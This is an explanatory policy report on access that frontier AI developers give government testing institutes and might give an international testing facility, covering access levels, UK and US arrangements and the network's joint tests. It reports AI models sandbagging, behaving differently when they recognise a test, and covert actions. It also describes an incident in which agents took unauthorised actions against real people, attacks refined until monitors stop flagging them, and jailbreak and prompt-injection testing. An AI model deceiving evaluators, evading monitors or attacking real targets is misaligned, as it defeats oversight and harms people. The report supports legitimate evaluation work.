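# Access to frontier AI models for an international testing facility

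## What an international testing facility would need from developers

An international testing facility for artificial intelligence would be a body, owned or staffed by several states, that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities on their behalf. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time, and its developer is the company that trains it. No such facility exists as of December 2026, but a few governments have their own testing bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published before it changed its name in February 2025, lists among the institute's targets the misuse of chemistry and biology, offensive hacking, AI agents that might escape human oversight, and the strength of the safeguards that developers build in. A shared facility would do this work for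 states that have no institute of their own.

Proposals for something like an international testing facility go back at least to 2023. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) worried that there were too few independent evaluators, that nobody coordinated their work and that the incentives were bad. They listed six publicly known outside evaluators but did not present the list as complete. They proposed a consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators that would coordinate risk evaluations and produce standards. The companies being tested would therefore belong to the body that organises the tests.

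In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. States would have the larger role. National regulators might require risk assessments and approve models before release, and the agency would harmonise and monitor those national regimes.

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and asked members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Neither the United States nor China, home to the leading developers, had signed when it was published. Two months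 earlier, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a narrower, US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release, as Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). It would be modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

The September statement calls for evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks" but doesn't specify how much access is sufficient. An international testing facility would own none of the models it tests, so nearly all of its work would depend on how much access developers give it.

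### Weights, API access, unmitigated versions and checkpoints

A language model is a very large file of numbers, plus a much shorter program that combines them. The numbers are the weights. Training sets them by adjusting each one slightly, over and over, until the model predicts its training text well. When the model runs, the program cuts the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. Researchers call the intermediate results activations. At the end every token that could come next has a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

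p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Anyone who holds the weights and the program can run the model on their own computers, train it further and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot take the copy back. So developers mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private and offer API access. The customer sends a query over the internet, the model runs on the developer's computers, and only the answer comes back. The developer can log the queries, limit their number or cut the customer off.

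Customers get a model with safety measures on it. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters, separate models called classifiers that scan what goes in and what comes out. An unmitigated version has neither, since either one alone can still block a request. Testers want this version because they learn almost nothing from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past it. AISI asked developers for a "helpful only" model, which lacks the training to refuse, alongside the version meant for release, and for a way to switch the other safeguards on and off. But according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google DeepMind gave outside groups its Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro models before deployment only with the safety training in place.

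A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. Testers can use checkpoints to see how an ability developed, and they can start testing before the product is finished. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on early "proxy" models for that reason, though it said that how similar a proxy must be to the finished model is an open question.

### Three levels of access

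Evaluators, companies and regulators have used words like "access" loosely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by defining three levels of access, which they matched to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the previous one and covers information and time as well as the model itself.

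| Level | What the tester can see and change | What the developer explains | Time | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Queries and answers; the model's written reasoning; checkpoints; a version without refusal training; filters on or off | Topics left out of the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, a list of safeguards, brief assertions about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Obvious dangers and a rough idea of the upper limit of ability |
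| 2, grey-box | Further training on the tester's own data; token probabilities; sampling settings; the filters' responses | Tool configurations and how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | Better estimates of ability, including abilities that safety training has hidden |
| 3, white-box | Activations, gradients and logits, to read and to alter; further training towards any goal the tester defines; the filters themselves | Contents of the datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Evidence on whether the model is hiding something, and the most accurate estimates |

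The term "black-box" is slightly misleading here. It refers to the model's internals, so an unmitigated version still belongs to level 1, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. The line between grey-box and white-box access also varies between papers. Charnock and colleagues, who include Stephen Casper, place ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) in level 2, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) counted it as white-box in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

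Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 for minor updates, level 2 for models with a significant jump in ability, and level 3 when the release decision depends on the result. They thought level 2 was "clearly within reach" of developers in January 2026. They were less confident about level 3 because they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. They worked from public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

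### One test at each level

Suppose the facility wants to know whether a new model would give real help to someone with little training who is trying to make a biological weapon. If it followed AISI's methods, specialists would first map the steps where such a person would normally get stuck. They would then write a marking scheme and questions about those steps that are safe to ask but hard to answer without the relevant knowledge. Human experts would answer the same questions to provide a baseline for the model's score. The facility could do all of this before it had any access to the model.

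At level 1, the testers ask the unmitigated version the questions, and a second AI model marks the answers against the scheme. Experts then question the model freely. If the scores are worrying, the facility can run what AISI calls a human uplift study, in which volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks, some with the model and some with only an internet search. A high score shows that the model can do what is being tested, but a low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, the testers may have worded their questions badly, or the model may still have some tendency to refuse. If developers let testers see the model's written reasoning, it helps them tell these cases apart.

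Level 2 lets the testers challenge the low score by fine-tuning the model on question-and-answer sets from the same area of biology, kept separate from the test questions, and running the test again. If the score jumps after a small amount of training, the model probably already had the knowledge. Fine-tuning also imitates what an outsider could do with stolen weights or with a fine-tuning service sold by the developer. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

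Token probabilities help with rare answers. Say the model gives a correct and dangerous reply to some question once in fifty attempts. A tester who samples 100 replies still has a 13 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.98 to the power of 100). If the question is multiple-choice, the probabilities show directly how much weight the model puts on each option. For a longer answer, the tester supplies the text and adds up the logarithms of its token probabilities:

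log P(answer) = Σ_k log p(token k | everything before it)

This works only for the exact wording the tester supplies, and if the model reasons at length before answering, the result also depends on that reasoning. Still, testers learn more from each query. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer unable to offer testers more time could partly compensate this way.

After level 2, it is still possible that the model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. With access to activations, testers can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a pattern in the model's internal numbers. They might train it on cases where they know the model withheld the answer, then run it on the wrong answers in the biology test. They can also alter the activations to suppress whatever pattern goes with "this is a test" and see whether the score changes. Gradients measure how much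 an output would shift if an internal number changed slightly. Testers can use them in a program that searches for inputs that break the safeguards, including gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

Some evidence suggests that activations hold information that written reasoning leaves out. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model, the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 0.8 per cent of cases, while probes and related tools found signs of such recognition in 6.5 per cent. Those figures concern recognising a test, not deliberately failing one, and a probe can be wrong. For a biology test, then, level 3 mostly affects how far to trust a reassuring result.

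A copy of the weights adds little to this list. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, every attack, interpretability method and kind of fine-tuning also works through an interface that lets the tester run any process on the model without copying its weights.

### Whether black-box access is enough

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of closed models had, as far as public information showed, examined only inputs and outputs. Their central objection to this approach is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none does. Understanding the model's internal workings could in principle supply the missing evidence, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet do this thoroughly for a large model.

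Casper and colleagues also raise practical objections to black-box access. The results depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask, and a developer who knows the questions can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. A language model's explanation of its own decision often doesn't match how it reached that decision. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, came from researchers who had used white-box methods on an open model and then tried the results on the closed one. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and internal test results.

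The counterargument is that a test for dangerous capabilities has a narrower purpose than an audit. The facility in the example needs to find out how much the model can help a determined person, who will usually only be able to send it queries. Testing a good unmitigated version measures this fairly directly. AISI's list of needs fits this view. It covers the helpful-only model, switchable safeguards, fine-tuning through an API, and regular talks with the developer's technical staff, but not activations or weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access on similar grounds, as the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in practice, and they carry fewer risks for the developer than deeper access does. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access.

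The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "black box". Casper and colleagues complained that auditors could not study a model apart from its filters, but level 1 in the later scheme lets auditors switch the filters off. Part of the disagreement would remain even with a shared definition. AISI's list includes fine-tuning, so even the modest position requires some level 2 access. The reply also relies on the assumption that an unmitigated model will show what it can do when asked, which has become less safe as models have got better at telling tests from real use.

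Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers and so has an interest in wider access, reports an experiment on this with OpenAI's o3, a model now well behind the frontier. When researchers removed passages about being in a test from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in another set of runs, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow. It measured only misbehaviour, though, so it does not show that a model would also hide what it knows about biology during a test.

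The access a facility needs depends on what it wants to be able to tell its member states. A good version of the model without safety mitigations is often enough to report that the model is dangerous. Reporting that a model lacks some ability requires at least fine-tuning, and also access to activations if the model might be sandbagging. A facility whose findings decide releases would spend much of its time on reports that a model lacks an ability.

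### Four ways to arrange access

A level of access defines what testers can do with a model, but not where the model runs or who controls the computer. Developers and a facility could arrange hosting and control in four ways.

API access is the easiest to set up, since the model stays where it is, and it can still allow in-depth testing. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that would let a remote auditor run white-box tools without holding the weights, and a variant in which auditors write their tests against a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. They also say that nobody has worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure, because some combinations of outputs would let a clever user reconstruct the weights. The facility also has to trust the developer to run the model it says it is running and to keep the facility's questions confidential, since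 they pass through the company's machines. AISI wanted guarantees that developers would not log its questions.

In on-premises testing, the model stays at a guarded site belonging to the developer or the facility, and the testers go there. This is usually compared to the IAEA's inspections. Casper and colleagues note that the agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who examine nuclear facilities in person. The idea gained ground among developers in 2026. In September, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter welcoming companies' calls to place outside evaluators inside their organisations. The signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on what they find.

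A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read. The developer would load the model's weights into it and the facility would load its test questions, and neither could inspect the other's material. The hardware would issue a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program running inside. Enclaves suit evaluations in which both sides have secrets, the problem that *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) addresses. Charnock and colleagues thought in January 2026 that privacy tools of this kind still had to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone could rely on them at scale.

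A facility with custody of a model's weights holds its own copy on computers it controls. It could then repeat a test a year later or try a method the developer had not approved, and the developer could not read its questions or cut off its access partway through a test. The facility would also become one more place from which someone could steal the model, and if an American developer gave a copy to a facility abroad, the transfer could count as an export.

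## What developers have given the British and American testing institutes

The closest precedents for a shared facility are two national institutes that already test unreleased models. These are Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Developers have given them considerable access, including to models with the safeguards off. But in the main public accounts, neither institute holds the weights of a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private).

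### Promises and agreements since 2023

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November, at the Bletchley Park summit, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to AISI. By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release.

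The American agreements followed in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding covering access to new models before and after public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Such a memorandum usually records what the parties intend to do, and neither can normally sue if the other stops. The American institute sits inside NIST, the US standards agency, which said it would work closely with the British institute on feedback to the companies. The two institutes had agreed in April to share access to models and test them jointly. They published a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

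More companies have joined since. AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI the same month and said it had updated its memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

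Developers have given all of this voluntarily. The British government also has a relationship with Anthropic that is unrelated to testing. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the company had agreed to help transform public services, just as the government was changing AISI's focus. An international testing facility would probably have no such business to offer developers.

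### Models, safeguards and reasoning

OpenAI describes itself in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) as one of the first companies to enter voluntary agreements of this sort. Between May and August 2025 it worked with AISI on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, mostly those against biological misuse. CyberScoop summarised what the company said it had handed over:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not made public
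- test models without any guardrails
- internal guidance on its safety policies
- access to the models that OpenAI uses internally to monitor safety
- other custom tools

These items are more useful together than separately. With the policy guidance, testers know which answers OpenAI counts as violations, so they don't spend weeks extracting answers the company allows. If they can also see what a monitoring model flags, they can keep adjusting an attack until the monitor no longer flags it.

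OpenAI also benefited from giving access. In the American part of the work, researchers combined software vulnerabilities with a known technique for hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent about half the time. According to NIST, both OpenAI and Anthropic have described concrete security improvements that came out of CAISI's research, which it carried out with AISI. Some of the access developers provide therefore also gets them cheap security testing by specialists.

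Anthropic has given access over a longer stretch of development. It wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that both institutes could use its systems "at various stages of model development". In November 2025, AISI reported on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, it tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, about a month after Anthropic had announced the model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this checkpoint completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, which no model had completed before. A tester with access only to the earlier version would have underestimated the model.

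An accident provided good evidence in 2026 that the AI Security Institute (AISI) still works with weakened safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

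The follow-up shows that AISI could read at least some of a model's written reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original test in simulation and studied what Anthropic's Mythos 5 did and how it reasoned. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. In other runs it attacked even though it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The mismatch is hard to find without both access to the reasoning and the freedom to rerun the test many times.

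AISI has also had access to companies' defences. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. The publication refers to companies in the plural, so OpenAI is probably not the only developer to have given AISI access to its monitors.

In terms of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues defined, most of this is level 1. The monitoring models may go further, depending on whether testers could inspect them or only send them queries. OpenAI's list does not include fine-tuning, activations or weights, although custom tools could mean almost anything. AISI has the skills for deeper work. It has published on white-box methods since July 2025, and with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, it doesn't need permission. In October 2026 it reported on open-weight protein models and found that filtering their training data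 might not hold up against fine-tuning. (At least one American developer has placed weights in a US national laboratory, but that is a different kind of arrangement.)

### What remains undisclosed

For many models, the public can't tell what access either institute received. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

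The government chooses when to disclose access. The public cases are likely to be the ones that make AISI or a developer look good, plus a few that went wrong. AISI may also have had access to models that haven't been mentioned publicly.

Developers' own safety documents don't always show how deep outside testers' access went. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* partly credits internal and external testing for the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards). Outsiders can test for jailbreaks on the ordinary product with every safeguard on, so the mention of external testing reveals little about what further access they had.

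### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a route by which the US government can see certain models before anyone else outside the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it is meant to work:

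1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model passes the classified threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks participating developers to make such a model available to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

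The 30 days are a maximum, so a review could be much shorter. Accounts also differ on when the period ends. University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* describes it as lasting until a broader release, which could come later than release to trusted partners. It also mentions a clause in which the government commits not to turn the voluntary process into a licensing regime.

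The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary cybersecurity assessments, so it is narrower than AISI's programme, which also covers biology, chemistry and loss of human oversight. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that the framework also leaves out open-weight models. The government had not published the rules, so the article relies on people familiar with a private meeting between officials and the companies.

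At the start of August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the framework document, the measurements or the starting date. By the middle of the month, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that it had decided not to release the framework at all. In September, organisations from both the left and the right wrote a letter asking for it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

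The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also objects that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It suggests that government-funded research centres that take no money from developers should assess the standards. Secrecy about hacking tests is easy to justify, since a detailed threshold might help attackers or let developers train to the test. But it would prevent an international facility from reproducing the American test or judging how much a pass is worth.

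It is doubtful that the system is voluntary in practice. In late June, before the framework existed, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had received an export order covering its newest models two weeks before that request, and that the Commerce Department lifted the order at the end of June. OpenAI had just seen a competitor receive an order, so it had good reason to take a request seriously. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White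 House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

### The request to test American models first

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to vetted American organisations only. It did not submit the model to AISI beforehand. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without doing so. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including international ones, as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to collaborate closely with industry, including Anthropic.

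At that point the problem seemed limited to Anthropic, since AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out the same week. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that AISI had recently documented bad behaviour by Mythos 5, but that Anthropic had given no reason for leaving the institute out and had not linked the decision to those findings.

Another explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and called this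 "our policy with every new frontier model". Politico also reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. The request is therefore the most likely reason for the missing Mythos 5.1 test, though Anthropic declined to comment.

Taken literally, the policy only requires AISI to wait until the American review is finished. AISI can still test before release if that review ends early enough, but it gets no pre-release test if the review lasts until launch day, even though nobody has formally refused one.

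Mythos 5.1 is the only model that these reports clearly show was withheld. Anthropic's announcement limited it to US organisations, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test these models, but he relied on the Politico story, and neither company had answered his request for confirmation.

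The interruption seems to have been short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. This was 17 days after the request became public and about five weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1. Both figures are only rough guides to how long AISI went without early access. The date of the original request is not public, and *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's story, does not name any model that AISI received after the reversal. Neither the White House nor the companies had responded to Reuters by the time it published.

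AISI kept working in the meantime, and on 28 September it published findings on GPT-6 Astra, which it had already tested. The request affected only new models, which are the ones a pre-release tester exists to test.

### Whether a shared facility could expect the same

There is a reasonable case that an international facility could get similar access. OpenAI and Anthropic have already worked out how to give an outside government body models without safeguards, along with details of the safeguards themselves, and they could reuse those procedures. They also benefit from the test results. More companies have signed agreements each year, and a developer facing requests from a dozen national institutes might well prefer to deal with one facility.

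But AISI had advantages that an international facility would find hard to copy. It came out of a conversation between a prime minister and the three most important company heads, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Anthropic says governments are useful testers because of their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. AISI can get some of that expertise from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, with which it has published joint work. The facility would need several countries' security agencies to contribute people and secrets to a shared staff, and developers would have to trust all of those people, whereas giving AISI access means trusting one allied state.

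Even that trust didn't protect AISI from decisions made in Washington. Britain had a written agreement with the American institute to share access to models. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain had also asked in June for an exemption from the export order on Anthropic's models, and that a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. It's hard to see why a group of states that includes less close allies would do better. The quick reversal in October is somewhat reassuring, but a facility whose findings determine whether models are released can't easily wait five weeks for a political dispute to be settled.

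The facility might also have to wait for the US government to finish its review. Charnock and colleagues recommend a minimum of 20 working days, or 28 calendar days. If the US government used its full 30 days first, the two reviews would take 58 days. Running them at the same time would take 30 days, but the September request ruled that out for AISI.

American membership of the facility might solve this, since the US government would have less reason to insist on going first if its own staff were taking part in the tests. The joint tests of 2024 worked roughly that way. But the facility would then depend on how the White House treats its own testers. In November 2026 officials at CAISI, which recent reports call CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). American staff at the facility might also know the classified thresholds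 and be unable to tell their colleagues. If the White House asked a developer to hold a model back, the facility would have no more legal power to get it than AISI had in September, unless the United States had promised not to interfere.

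## The joint tests run by the international network of institutes

AISI and CAISI also belong to a network of ten government testing bodies that have tested models together. These joint tests are the closest thing so far to a working international testing facility. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. According to the UK government, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator.

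| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B (open-weight) | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (hacking) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (both open-weight) | Harmful requests in ten languages, two hacking benchmarks |
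| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), Britain (hacking) | One closed model, the others open-weight, all unnamed | Office-style tasks in nine languages, two hacking benchmarks |

### The 2024 pilot

The three lead institutes each ran the same model on public benchmarks and met weekly to compare results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but the aim was to learn how to test together.

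On GSM8K, a set of maths problems for schoolchildren, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent, against 96.4 for the United States and 94.8 for Britain. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2.

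The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. Here the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall *R* (how much of the right answer it includes):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean institute added four examples, and the score was 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompts, and the score was 82.7. If the three had agreed beforehand that a score of 80 was the danger line, only the American institute would have reported that the model had crossed it.

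None of these SQuAD2.0 scores was a mistake, and the network suggested reporting the spread of results across prompting strategies. For a dangerous ability, the highest score is usually the one that matters, because someone planning an attack would also work on their prompts.

### Ten languages and a French hacking benchmark

In the second exercise, Singapore ran more than 6,000 newly translated prompts through both models on its own testing platform, and speakers of each language marked the answers. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, but the gap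 could be much larger on particular tests. When Japan ran its own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English.

A third AI model also marked the answers, and it disagreed with the human markers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent. Often when they disagreed, the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful content, and the AI marker had treated the warning as sufficient.

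The human markers also had problems. Canada's institute pointed out that *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt asking for help to infringe its copyright no longer tested anything there. The Malay translation of a request to "forge" handwriting used a more neutral word meaning "copy". An international staff is well placed to catch such errors, but its members also have to agree on what counts as harmful, which is probably easier for bioweapons than for copyright.

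Britain tested Mistral Large on hacking. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), it ran 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark ten times each in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each. The network's members had agreed on all the prompts for this part beforehand, which made the review faster than in the pilot. France had let Britain run a benchmark developed for France's own use, and a shared facility would depend on that kind of cooperation.

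### Agents that leak data and agents that hack

Nine members took part in the third exercise. The United States did not, although the hacking tests used a version of Cybench written by the US centre, CAISI. Singapore gave agents 156 tasks in each language. Some were openly criminal, some were ordinary tasks with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and others were ordinary but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of messages when one contains a password. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the closed model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the open one about 23 per cent.

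Those figures are less alarming than they look, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools. They are also imprecise, because each result comes from a single run. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46 per cent, chance alone gives a margin of roughly 8 percentage points either way. The AI markers did worse than in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent.

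For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, E and F, on Cybench and an easier benchmark called Intercode. They started from the same settings and then changed one at a time. One of these was the temperature, a number that divides every token's score before the program turns the scores into probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39 per cent but hardly affected Model F. Seah and colleagues suspect that Model F's other sampling settings, which already excluded the least likely tokens, explain the difference. (UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, has the two models the wrong way round.)

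The number of attempts mattered too. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. A tester who tried each of those tasks only once could easily have recorded a failure on one the model could solve.

Faults in the test environment caused some failures. A search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. In one task the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser.

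### Guidance instead of tests in 2026

The network doesn't seem to have run a fourth exercise. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for every joint exercise published by October 2026 and found only these three. The closest thing to a fourth was a follow-up to the third exercise by two members, Singapore and South Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how they used 12 routine office tasks to test whether agents would leak data when nobody was attacking them.

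The network as a whole has turned to writing guidance. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping logs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that more guidance will follow, particularly on agents, but does not announce another joint test.

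### What the choice of models leaves open

The network probably never used an unreleased model or any access that an ordinary customer couldn't get. The pilot and the second exercise used only open-weight models. The third exercise is less certain because it tested a closed model as an agent and used another as a marker, and Seah and colleagues neither name them nor explain how the institutes got access to them. But they cite the developer's own description of the languages that the tested model supports, and both Singapore and South Korea were able to run it, which suggests that it was on sale through a normal API.

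An open model was a sensible choice for comparing methods, since every institute could run the same weights. It also meant that no developer had to trust the network, and nobody had to negotiate which of ten governments' staff could use the model, where the transcripts would be stored or who could publish the results. The exercises are good evidence that states can agree on prompts, settings and marking, and that they will show each other their mistakes. Because the model was open, they provide very little evidence about whether Anthropic or OpenAI would give a joint body a model before release.

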